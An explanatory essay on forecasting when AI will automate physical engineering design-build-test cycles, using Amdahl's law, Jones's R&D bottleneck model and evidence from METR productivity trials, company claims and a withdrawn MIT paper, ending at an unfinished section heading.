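# Forecasting when AI will automate physical engineering design cycles

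## What a design cycle is and what automating it would mean

A design cycle is one full pass through designing, building and testing a physical product, including what the engineers learn for the next pass. Engineers write down what the product has to do and work out a shape, circuit or chemical recipe that should do it. A factory or laboratory makes an example, and tests show where it falls short. Engineers often call this the design-build-test loop, and they usually repeat it several times. *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (Thomke, 1998) describes this kind of experimentation as a basic activity of innovation that takes up a significant part of its cost and time.

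Artificial intelligence (AI) is used mostly in the design step of the cycle. Trained models predict which compounds will be stable, generate shapes for metal parts and write the code that describes a circuit. Agents, AI programs that carry out a long series of steps towards a goal, can combine many of those tasks. Forecasting when AI will automate design cycles means estimating how much more of the work AI will do and how much sooner the product will be finished as a result. AI can take over much more of the work without shortening the cycle by much, because a large part of the cycle is spent waiting for a factory, for a battery to wear out or for patients to complete a trial.

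### The loop in four products

Chip engineers start from targets for speed and power, choose an architecture and describe the circuit's behaviour in code. They check the code in simulation, a stage called verification, and convert it into a layout of transistors and wires. At tape-out they release the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry fabricates the chip, and the engineers test it. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a leading-edge chip to market usually takes 18 to 36 months, a team of hundreds and well over $400 million. Fabrication is much slower than simulation, and one tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, so engineers test and revise the design in simulation as much as they can first.

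A solid electrolyte is the layer inside some new batteries that lithium ions cross during charging. Chemists choose a composition, make it, build it into a small cell, and measure how well it conducts and how long the cell lasts. A promising material then goes through the same loop in bigger cells, battery packs and vehicles. In *The A-Sample* (2022), the battery maker SES AI allows five years or more for laboratory research, one to three years for small industrial cells, and one to two years each for full-size cells, packs and test vehicles, so the total can exceed ten years. That is one company's account, but the consultancy CRU also gives roughly ten years, from laboratory to mass market, for the two main battery chemistries in use today.

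To develop a drug, researchers pick a disease target and a mechanism, look for a molecule that acts on the target, make the molecule, and test it in cells, then animals, then people. According to *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026), clinical trials alone take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug.

The metal bracket, a part that holds one component to another, has the shortest loop of the four. An engineer lists the bolt positions, the loads and a target mass, draws a shape and computes the stresses. A workshop machines or prints the part, and the engineer tests it under vibration and load. According to NASA's *Evolved Structures* (2023), an engineer using AI design software needs about an hour to encode the requirements, the software takes about another hour to generate designs, and fabrication takes between one day and three weeks. Those times cover only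 the work up to a finished part, and a part for an airliner takes longer. GE needed just under ten months to take a 3D-printed jet-engine bracket from design to production, including approval from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, according to GE Aerospace's *Readying the first additive manufactured part for the GEnx engines* (2018).

Oettl divides innovation into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. In software, nearly all of this happens inside a computer, so an AI system can repeat the cycle thousands of times. But testing drugs and chips requires physical processes, which slow the cycle to the pace of the factory or clinic.

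### Elapsed time and working time

Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start to the end of a stage or cycle, including waiting. Working time is the hours that people or machines spend working. A speed-up is the old elapsed time divided by the new. It can look very large or very small depending on whether someone measured elapsed or working time, and over which stages.

The speed-up from automating design depends on which time is counted, as a bracket for a NASA balloon telescope shows. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) compares two expert engineers with a commercial generative-design program (software that evolves a shape from the loads and constraints) on the same problem. The engineers needed two days, while the program needed about an hour after one engineer had spent about 30 minutes encoding the requirements. If a working day has eight hours, human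 working time fell from 32 hours to half an hour, a factor of 64. The elapsed time of the design stage fell from 16 working hours to one and a half, a speed-up of about 11. If fabrication then takes three weeks in both cases, the slow end of NASA's range, the total falls from 17 working days to a little over 15, a speed-up of 1.1.

All of those numbers describe the same bracket. The first is useful to a manager deciding how many engineers to hire, and the last to someone waiting for the part.

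### Three events behind the word "automated"

Forecasts about automated engineering often fail to distinguish three events. In *unaided design*, AI turns written requirements into a design that is ready to build, without human help along the way. In an *unattended cycle*, machines do everything, including building and testing, and use the results in the next pass. A *tenfold speed-up* means that the whole cycle takes a tenth of its former elapsed time, whether people or machines do the work. Marketing adds to the confusion. In *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, Downing (2026) found that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip design software, all offered AI agents but meant different things by "autonomous".

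An AI agent has already designed a small product without human help. Krishna and colleagues, whose company Verkor builds chip-design agents, gave their agent a 219-word requirements document for a simple processor core, along with manuals and a reference simulator. In 12 hours the agent wrote the circuit code and its own tests, traced its bugs and produced several versions of a finished layout. The best version ran at 1.48 GHz in timing analysis, below the 1.6 GHz in the requirements, and its benchmark score roughly matched that of a budget Intel chip from 2011. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no foundry runs, so the core was never fabricated or physically tested, and no product reached users sooner.

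It is unclear how much human help an agent can receive and still count as "unaided". In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents also wrote and verified a processor, but a person set the goals at each stage, proposed directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. According to the records for the three design changes the team adopted, the person sent the coordinating agent 11 messages, and that agent sent its workers 18 tasks and 24 reviews. Eleven messages is light supervision, but choosing out-of-order execution is one of the larger decisions in designing a processor. Even Verkor's staff decided when their agent's run should end.

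An unattended cycle is harder to find. Battery research comes close, having automated the physical work before the choice of experiments. The robots in *ALBATROSS* (2025) mix electrolytes, assemble coin cells and test them, but having AI choose the experiments is still on the project's list of next steps. A laboratory could close that loop without an AI designer by having a simple program work through a fixed list of recipes. This would hardly shorten the cycle, because the bottleneck in *ALBATROSS* is the long-term testing of cells. A single ageing test can take years, according to *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025), and a robot cannot run it any faster than a technician.

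Fast design alone does not close the loop either. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI models and physics calculations cut 32.6 million candidate materials to 23, 18 of them with new compositions, in under 80 hours on about a thousand cloud machines. The team then took four compounds to the laboratory, but its attempts to make three of them yielded a well-known form of lithium yttrium chloride instead. People took over at that point, whereas in an unattended cycle the software would learn from the failure and choose again. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) therefore classes the study as closer to screening followed by validation than to a fully autonomous loop.

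The NASA brackets are the best example of a tenfold speed-up with people still at work throughout. McClelland said in NASA's *Generative Design* that an engineer can have a designed, analysed and fabricated prototype in hand "in as little as one week". Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware* gives McClelland's estimate that this is about ten times faster than the agency's normal process. A person still encodes the requirements, outside machine shops cut the metal, and the algorithms, in McClelland's words, "do need a human eye". McClelland developed the method and is describing a good week, so the estimate is probably somewhat high. It also implies that the normal process takes around ten weeks for a part that took two engineers two days to design. Most of the remaining time must go to fabrication and to passing the work between designer, stress analyst and machinist, and the software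 saves time mainly by removing those hand-offs.

### Writing a question that can be settled

"When will AI design chips?" has at least three defensible answers. AI already has, if Verkor's core counts. It already does so in part, if the test is a commercial chip that AI helped to design. It may be years away from doing so, if the question means a leading-edge product with no engineers involved. A forecaster can specify which is meant by defining a product class, start and end points for measuring time, a quality standard, and an agreed record for checking the outcome.

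The product class matters because a word like "chip" covers a wide range of products. Verkor's core, without its memory caches, occupies less than 0.003 square millimetres. Jalapeño, the chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run AI models, has a computing die about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

Jalapeño also shows how much the measured length of a design cycle depends on where it starts and ends. OpenAI (2026) counts nine months from initial design to tape-out and credits its own models with speeding up "parts" of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months to the same tape-out, starting from the first hiring in mid-2024. They also report that most of the production is due at the end of 2027, roughly three and a half years after that hiring. The usual 18 to 36 months runs to market, so comparing it with OpenAI's nine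 months to tape-out makes the work look two to four times faster than usual. The three and a half years to most of the production suggests no speed-up.

A quality standard keeps weak results from counting as success, which is especially important for batteries. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023) points out that laboratory coin cells routinely contain a large excess of lithium and electrolyte, which can hide how a material would perform in a real battery. It also describes Envia, a start-up that was close to securing an investment from General Motors until the carmaker failed to reproduce its results. The Envia case illustrates why a developer's own announcement is the weakest record to rely on. Benchmarks are more neutral but measure less. The best agent scored 16.6% on a chip-design benchmark from Nvidia and the start-up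 ChipAgents, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. A score threshold on that benchmark could settle a forecasting question about design tasks, but not whether any resulting chip works.

With those parts in place, the vague question about chips becomes one about unaided design:

> By 31 December 2028, will an AI system have taken a complete processor, including its caches, from a written specification to tape-out at a commercial foundry with no human instruction, edit or approval along the way, and will the first chips meet the specification's targets for function and clock rate? A yes requires a published log of the run and measurements by a laboratory independent of the developer.

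Verkor's core would fail several of the question's criteria, which suggests that meeting them would require something new. The deadline is a placeholder, and a forecaster can ask the same question with several different deadlines and compare the probabilities.

The unattended cycle needs a product whose building and testing robots can already handle, so electrolytes suit it:

> Will both of these have happened by 31 December 2030? A laboratory has published a run of ten consecutive cycles in which machines chose an electrolyte, mixed it, built it into cells of at least one ampere-hour, tested the cells and used the results to choose the next electrolyte, with no person intervening from the first choice to the last test. A second laboratory has confirmed that the final electrolyte lasts 1,000 charges.

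Requiring ten cycles in a row rules out a single screening followed by a check. SES AI puts the lower end of the range for serious industrial cells at one ampere-hour, about two hundred times the capacity of a coin cell.

A tenfold speed-up needs a baseline, and GE's bracket supplies one. A tenth of ten months is about thirty days:

> By 31 December 2030, will a jet-engine maker have taken three consecutive replacement metal brackets from fixed requirements to FAA-approved production in 30 days or less each, measured from the date on the company's requirements to the date of the FAA's approval?

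The word "replacement" is there because GE's part replaced one already in service, and its designers had to stay close to drawings that the FAA had approved. The baseline is flawed because it includes setup work that a second bracket on the same machines would largely avoid. *The Devil Is In The Details* (Kellner, 2018) describes engineers spending several months getting a new line of printers ready for production. GE would therefore have become faster on its next bracket without any AI, so a careful forecaster would use the median of several past projects as the baseline.

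### Why the dates matter for takeoff

Takeoff is a period in which AI progress, or growth driven by AI, speeds up sharply because AI does the research and development. The three events would affect it differently. OpenAI describes a flywheel in which better chips lead to more capable models, which help to design the next chips. Unaided design would let a company start many more chips at once, and an unattended cycle would let output grow without more engineers and technicians, but one generation of chips can help to make the next sooner only if the cycle takes less time. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which would cap the speed-up there at about 1.4 times even with perfect AI. Duraisamy offers this as a mental model and allows that more capable AI might change the proportions. Someone who expects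 a fast takeoff therefore has to argue that physical cycles will shrink, or that progress in software, where testing is digital, can sustain the acceleration even if they don't.

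## Calculating the speed-up of a whole cycle from its stages

The speed-up ceiling of about 1.4 for commercial aviation comes from applying Amdahl's law to Duraisamy's 30%. Computer scientists use this law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. It also applies to a design cycle whose stages follow one another.

Suppose the stages have elapsed times t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ, and stage i speeds up by a factor sᵢ, so that it now takes tᵢ/sᵢ. The speed-up of the whole cycle, S, is the old total divided by the new one:

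$$S=\frac{t_1+t_2+\dots+t_n}{t_1/s_1+t_2/s_2+\dots+t_n/s_n}$$

If only one stage changes, and it used to take a share f of the total, dividing top and bottom by the old total gives

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f). If f is 0.3, the limit is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. For the whole cycle to become ten times faster, the stages that AI speeds up must have taken at least 90% of the old elapsed time.

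Each stage's share of the cycle has to be calculated from elapsed time. For NASA's telescope bracket with three weeks of fabrication, f is only 0.12, however many hours of work the software saves the engineers.

The formula also assumes that stages don't overlap. If programmers write a chip's software while the foundry fabricates the chip, finishing the software sooner speeds up the product only if the software would have been finished after the chip. The new total should also include any work that AI creates. If AI generates a design in an hour and an engineer spends a week checking it, the design stage takes a week and an hour.

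### Passes and time per pass

A project usually takes several design cycles, so

> elapsed time of a project = number of passes × elapsed time per pass

and the project's speed-up is the reduction in passes multiplied by the speed-up of each pass. Applying Amdahl's law to a single pass misses whatever AI does to the number of them.

A hypothetical project takes 24 months, in three passes of eight months each. In each pass, the engineers spend two months on design, four on building and two on testing.

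| Change | Passes | Months per pass | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| Design ten times faster | 3 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 1.29 |
| Design instant | 3 | 6 | 18 | 1.33 |
| One pass fewer | 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.5 |
| One pass fewer, design ten times faster | 2 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 1.94 |
| A single pass, design instant | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Building and testing take six months in each pass, and faster design doesn't shorten them. Dropping a pass removes those six months, so it saves more time than instant design does, even if every remaining stage is as slow as before.

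Spending longer on design can even shorten a project. If extra analysis saved this team a pass, the engineers could triple their design time, from two months per pass to six, and still finish in 24 months. An AI system that did the same analysis ten times as fast would need 0.6 months per pass, and the project would take 13.2 months. A forecaster who considers only how much AI speeds up the design stage may therefore miss AI's largest effect, which is that the first prototype is more often right.

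A rough estimate of that effect assumes that each pass has the same chance p of producing an acceptable product. The average number of passes is then 1/p, so raising p from one third to one half cuts the average from three passes to two. Real passes aren't independent, because engineers learn from each failure, but a company can estimate p from its own past projects. The gain is limited because any product that needs building and testing takes at least one pass.

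If design gets faster, teams may keep the same deadline and try more designs. The product would then be better, but the cycle would take just as long. To count that as a gain, a forecaster needs to measure progress as well as time.

### Jones's model of research tasks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that people should think about the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and which other inputs become the limit once intelligence is plentiful. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei is still optimistic about how fast AI could advance science. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints will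 slow progress more than he expects.

The economist Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's question into a formula. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research and development as a large set of tasks that together improve some outcome Z, such as the efficiency of a solar cell. Machines do a share γ of the tasks and people do the rest. "Machines" covers everything from AI to microscopes and centrifuges. M is how productive the machines are on average at the tasks they do, and θ is bottleneck strength. A laboratory with a fixed budget D spreads its money across the tasks so as to make the fastest progress, and the growth rate of Z is then

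$$\frac{\dot Z}{Z}=\frac{\zeta\,Z^{\varphi-1}D}{\left[\gamma\,(\mu/M)^{b}+(1-\gamma)\,(w/H)^{b}\right]^{1/b}},\qquad b=\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}$$

Here μ is the price of a unit of machine input, so μ/M is the cost of a unit of machine work. Similarly, w is the wage and H is human productivity, so w/H is the cost of a unit of human work. The bracket is an average cost of research work, and progress speeds up as that cost falls. The constant ζ only sets the scale, and φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder.

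The parameter θ determines which kind of average applies. At θ = 1, tasks combine as an arithmetic mean, so a very good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. At θ = −1, they combine as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the worst results. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the outcome depends only on the worst task, as with a rocket that has no engine. Jones gave an example in a 2026 talk (San Francisco Fed, *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026). If productivity is one on half of the tasks in a research problem and infinite on the other half, the harmonic mean is two. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean of the stage speed-ups, so it corresponds to θ = −1.

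### Ceilings on progress

To get numerical estimates from the model, Jones assumes that one third of research spending goes to machines. Labour accounts for about two thirds in US and OECD data, and Jones notes that part of the remainder goes to buildings and materials that AI couldn't replace. With θ = −1, if the tasks that now absorb a share s of the budget become infinitely productive, progress rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)², which is the ceiling on the gain from automating those tasks.

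| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | Share of present budget, s | Ceiling if spending stays put, 1/(1 − s) | Ceiling in Jones's model, 1/(1 − s)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the present machine tasks | 1/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All present machine tasks | 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 14/15 | 15 | 225 |

The ceiling of 2.25 requires infinitely good microscopes and test rigs as well as infinitely good AI. If AI takes over no human work, 1.44 is more realistic for physical engineering because it leaves half of the machine tasks as they are. The ceiling of 225, for AI that takes over 90% of human tasks, also requires infinitely good equipment. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the same rule lowers that ceiling to about 18.

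Most of the gain comes long before machines become infinitely good. If all machine tasks improve together, Jones's formula gives a factor of 1.23 when M doubles, 1.68 when it rises tenfold and 2.04 when it rises a hundredfold. A 10% improvement raises progress by only about 3%, because the effect of a small improvement is roughly its size multiplied by the machines' share of spending. Jones gives that share as the answer to Amodei's question about marginal returns, and it shrinks as the machines get better.

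Automating more human tasks speeds up progress far more. To make progress ten times faster at θ = −1, machines must take over at least about half of current human tasks, however good the machines are. If they take over 60%, their average productivity must also rise about a hundredfold, while at 80% a rise of about tenfold is enough. Automating more tasks is not enough by itself, though, because replacing a person with a machine that costs as much per unit of work gains nothing. If machines already did half of the tasks and took over the rest at their present average productivity, progress would be only 2.25 times faster.

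Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems that each think many times faster than a person. In Jones's model, these systems would achieve less than a tenfold gain if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer. Fields such as pure mathematics and software design are well below that limit. For a battery laboratory, that depends on whether robots can take over the mixing, assembling and testing, so running the whole cycle without people matters more for progress than having AI design without human help.

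These are all initial gains, and progress slows again afterwards if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Jones cites evidence that improvements have become harder to find across the whole economy and for Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

### Why Amdahl's law gives 1.5 and Jones gives 2.25

Both figures assume that a third of the work becomes free, but they differ in whether the money saved is spent on more labour. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on machine tasks and $2 million on people. When the machine tasks become instant and free, the laboratory gets through its work 1.5 times faster with the same staff, which is the speed-up from Amdahl's law. If it then spends the spare $1 million on people, it has 1.5 times as much labour for the remaining tasks. Those tasks also go 1.5 times faster, so the total speed-up is 1.5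 × 1.5 = 2.25.

The second factor applies only if spending more makes a stage faster, as it often does. A company can hire more technicians, rent a second milling machine or pay a workshop to make its part first. Spending more on battery ageing tests lets a laboratory test more cells at once, which may help it choose a better electrolyte, but each cell takes just as long to reach its thousandth charge unless the test itself changes. The unsquared ceiling is the right one for stages like these.

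Budgets also understate the importance of stages of this kind. Keeping a cell in a test cabinet for a year costs very little, but the test may determine when the battery goes on sale. A forecaster who uses shares of spending instead of shares of time in Amdahl's law will overstate the importance of the design stage. Jones's formula is suited to estimating how much progress a field gets for its money. The calculation with passes and stages is safer for forecasting when a particular product will be ready.

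### How strong the bottlenecks are

The ceilings are very sensitive to θ. The exponent in the rule is 1 − 1/θ for any negative θ, so it is 2 at θ = −1, 3 at θ = −½ and 1.5 at θ = −2. The ceiling for infinitely good machines at their present tasks is 3.4 at θ = −½ and 1.8 at θ = −2, a range that is tolerable for forecasting. If AI also takes over 90% of human tasks, the ceiling changes from 225 to 3,375 at θ = −½ and to 58 at θ = −2. However strong the bottlenecks, the gain from free machine tasks in the model never falls below 1.5, because the laboratory can always move the money it saves to everything else.

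Jones's main evidence for θ ≈ −1 comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), who estimated a research production function for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. But they estimated θ from differences among researchers, so −1 is not a measurement for physical engineering. How a strong scientist and a weaker one combine may be a poor guide to how a design program combines with a test rig. Two chemists can often cover for each other, but neither can replace a furnace, which suggests that θ is below −1 where building and testing matter most.

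Jones also argues from history. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a hard problem in biology, but Jones, in a talk, describes many further steps in drug design, most of them experimental, and expects far less than a tenfold gain from the program. Over five decades, the computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while economy-wide productivity roughly tripled.

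These examples make a θ far above zero hard to believe, since progress would then have exploded. They are weaker evidence for −1 in particular, because slow progress could also mean that ideas were getting harder to find or that the new tools covered only a small part of the work. Jones concedes that it is hard to say how to measure progress in economics.

The main objection is that thinking can replace some experiments. Amodei expects other inputs to hold AI back at first, and then expects AI to find ways around more and more of them, though never all. An engineer with a good enough simulation builds fewer prototypes, and a chemist with better predictions tests fewer compounds. In Jones's model this can happen in two ways. A simulation that replaces a physical test moves a task from people and test rigs to AI, which raises γ. Better judgement that makes five tests as informative as ten changes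 θ, which governs how easily one input substitutes for another. Either would reduce the number of passes in the calculation.

The disagreement is largely about how many physical tests a much better designer could skip. It could clearly skip some, as chip engineers already do by testing almost everything in simulation before tape-out. It couldn't skip the tests that a regulator or customer requires. New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's point that computing transformed key tasks in particle physics, yet people continued to perform a high share of the important research tasks. The debate about takeoff includes a similar argument over whether researchers' labour can replace computing power.

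### Measuring γ and θ for engineering

Researchers can already estimate γ by breaking a project into small tasks, having people and AI attempt each one, and counting the tasks on which AI is reliable and cheaper than people. Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system scored 21%. An engineering version would have to include machining, assembly and measurement, which written benchmarks leave out.

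Ordinary benchmark scores also hide bottlenecks, because a percentage of right answers is an arithmetic mean. A design that is 98% right may be useless if the other 2% makes the part crack.

Jones proposes estimating θ by experimentally varying the inputs and measuring the outcome. Metal brackets would suit this, since a pass through the cycle can take a few days. Teams would receive the same requirements but different amounts of AI design help and different numbers of prototypes, and the outcome would be the number of accepted designs each team finished in a month. If design and testing counted equally, ten times as much design with the same testing would multiply output by about 1.4 for a θ of −2, 1.8 for −1, and 2.3 for −½. Those differences are probably large enough to detect with a reasonable number of teams.

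The teams would have to be free to decide which prototypes to test and when to stop, because a fixed test plan would prevent the substitution that the experiment is meant to detect. The result would still apply only to brackets. A battery laboratory would need its own experiment, which could take years if it used real ageing tests.

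## Checking a claim that AI has sped up engineering work

Using these formulas requires a speed-up for each stage, which forecasters usually take from a company announcement or a published study. Before relying on the number, it is worth checking what was timed, what it was compared with and who reported it. Most evidence on how such claims go wrong comes from software, where researchers have measured AI's effect most carefully.

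### Where the clock starts and stops

A claim should specify which events started and stopped the clock. It fails this check if the clock starts after people have spent weeks preparing the requirements, or stops before the slow stages begin. OpenAI's nine-month figure for Jalapeño has the second problem because it ends at tape-out.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) shows how much the measured gain in software depends on where in the process measurement stops. The study tracked 718 firms from 2021 to 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code. Finished pieces of work, which firms count once the code is in use, rose so little that the change could not be distinguished from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. A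 vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a 30% increase that customers waiting for new features would barely notice.

### Measured and imagined baselines

Checking a claimed speedup requires knowing how long the same work takes without AI. McClelland had a measured baseline for the NASA telescope bracket because two engineers did the same job as the software. If a claim says the work "would have taken" a certain time, the baseline was usually imagined.

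Some careful researchers also use imagined baselines. The research group Epoch AI asks three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looked at records of seven of its staff working with a coding agent. In this exploratory work, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the time for those tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher responsible called this a soft upper bound and believed the true gain was substantially lower.

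Most often, though, the baseline is somebody's sense of how fast they used to work. METR has tested how reliable that is.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on large public projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Listing the tasks first prevented developers from inflating the results by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

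The developers completed 246 tasks and earned $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes after review. When the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

| | Change in working time with AI | As a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less | 1.64 |
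| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

The developers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster, even after weeks of using it. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. An engineering team may therefore predict its task times well and still be wrong about how AI affects them.

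Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their code very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues say that AI might speed up people working on small or unfamiliar projects, and that better models might speed up these developers too.

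The measured slowdown is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the AI models tested are now old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

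METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than those figures show. Some people refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. As AI improves, this kind of trial becomes harder to run, because the people who gain most from AI won't work without it.

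### Elapsed or working time

A claim about hours saved fails this check if the product still arrives on the same date. AI agents make it harder to separate working hours from elapsed time, because a person can start one and do something else while it runs. Some developers in METR's second trial struggled to say how long a task had taken for this reason.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot of METR's newest design, deals with part of the problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This figure measures working time, so a manager can't use it to work out when the faster program would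 be ready. It also compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

### Tasks that suit AI

A claimed speedup is less convincing if it comes from a short, self-contained task with an automatic score, or from a single showcase project. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a controlled trial, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a simple JavaScript web server in 56% less time than those without it. Becker and colleagues object that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the AI's training code.

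Data from METR's second trial give a rough idea of how much task choice matters. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. A company with these results that reported only those tasks would have claimed twice its overall gain. To check for this, a forecaster can ask what share of a team's projects over the past year resembled the one in the claim.

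### Quality and rework

If quality falls, the time saved in one stage is lost to rework in a later one. Chen and Stratton found that after their 718 firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes. The work of newer models still needs checking. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

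In physical engineering, the rework can be an entire pass through the design cycle. Suppose AI let the team in the hypothetical 24-month project design ten times faster, but the designs were slightly worse, so the project needed a fourth pass. It would take 24.8 months, longer than without AI.

Counts of results need the same check, since some results may prove wrong on inspection. Other chemists have disputed many of the new compounds that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported making.

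### Who reports the figure

Companies that sell AI or chip design software publish many of the largest speedup figures. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public. A claim fails this check if the seller is the only source and nobody else can see the data.

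A company can also have reasons to report a low figure. Anthropic has a warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its research, and in August 2026 it told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the speed-up had already passed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

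METR itself estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's estimate is better evidence than the company's word, but outsiders can't fully check it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

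### The withdrawn MIT paper

Authors with nothing to sell can also publish unreliable figures. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on the preprint site arXiv. It described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the company's teams that used an AI tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

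The paper looked like ideal evidence for forecasting physical engineering. It compared real teams in a working laboratory and followed the results through to finished products, so it would have passed most of the checks above.

The paper spread quickly. Toner-Rodgers submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and Nature covered it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist, the Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service among those that cited it. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. Others then repeated the coverage, including Wladawsky-Berger (2025) in a blog post that started from the Wall Street Journal's article.

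Within months, a computer scientist from outside MIT raised concerns about the paper, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*. Acemoglu and Autor took their own concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It had told Toner-Rodgers to request the paper's withdrawal. When no request came, it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, and arXiv removed it.

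MIT has not published its reviewers' findings, citing student privacy law, and has said only that the author is no longer at the university. The Atlantic had interviewed Toner-Rodgers for a podcast. When it added a note to the episode, it had received no reply to its request for comment.

Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting "projections about the effects of AI on science". A forecaster should disregard the 44% figure, even where a report cites it second-hand. Wladawsky-Berger added a postscript about MIT's statement, but other articles that repeated the figure may carry no such warning. The case also suggests asking whether outsiders can examine a study's data. METR published the data from its trials, which allowed TFD to reanalyse them.

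### Discounting a claim

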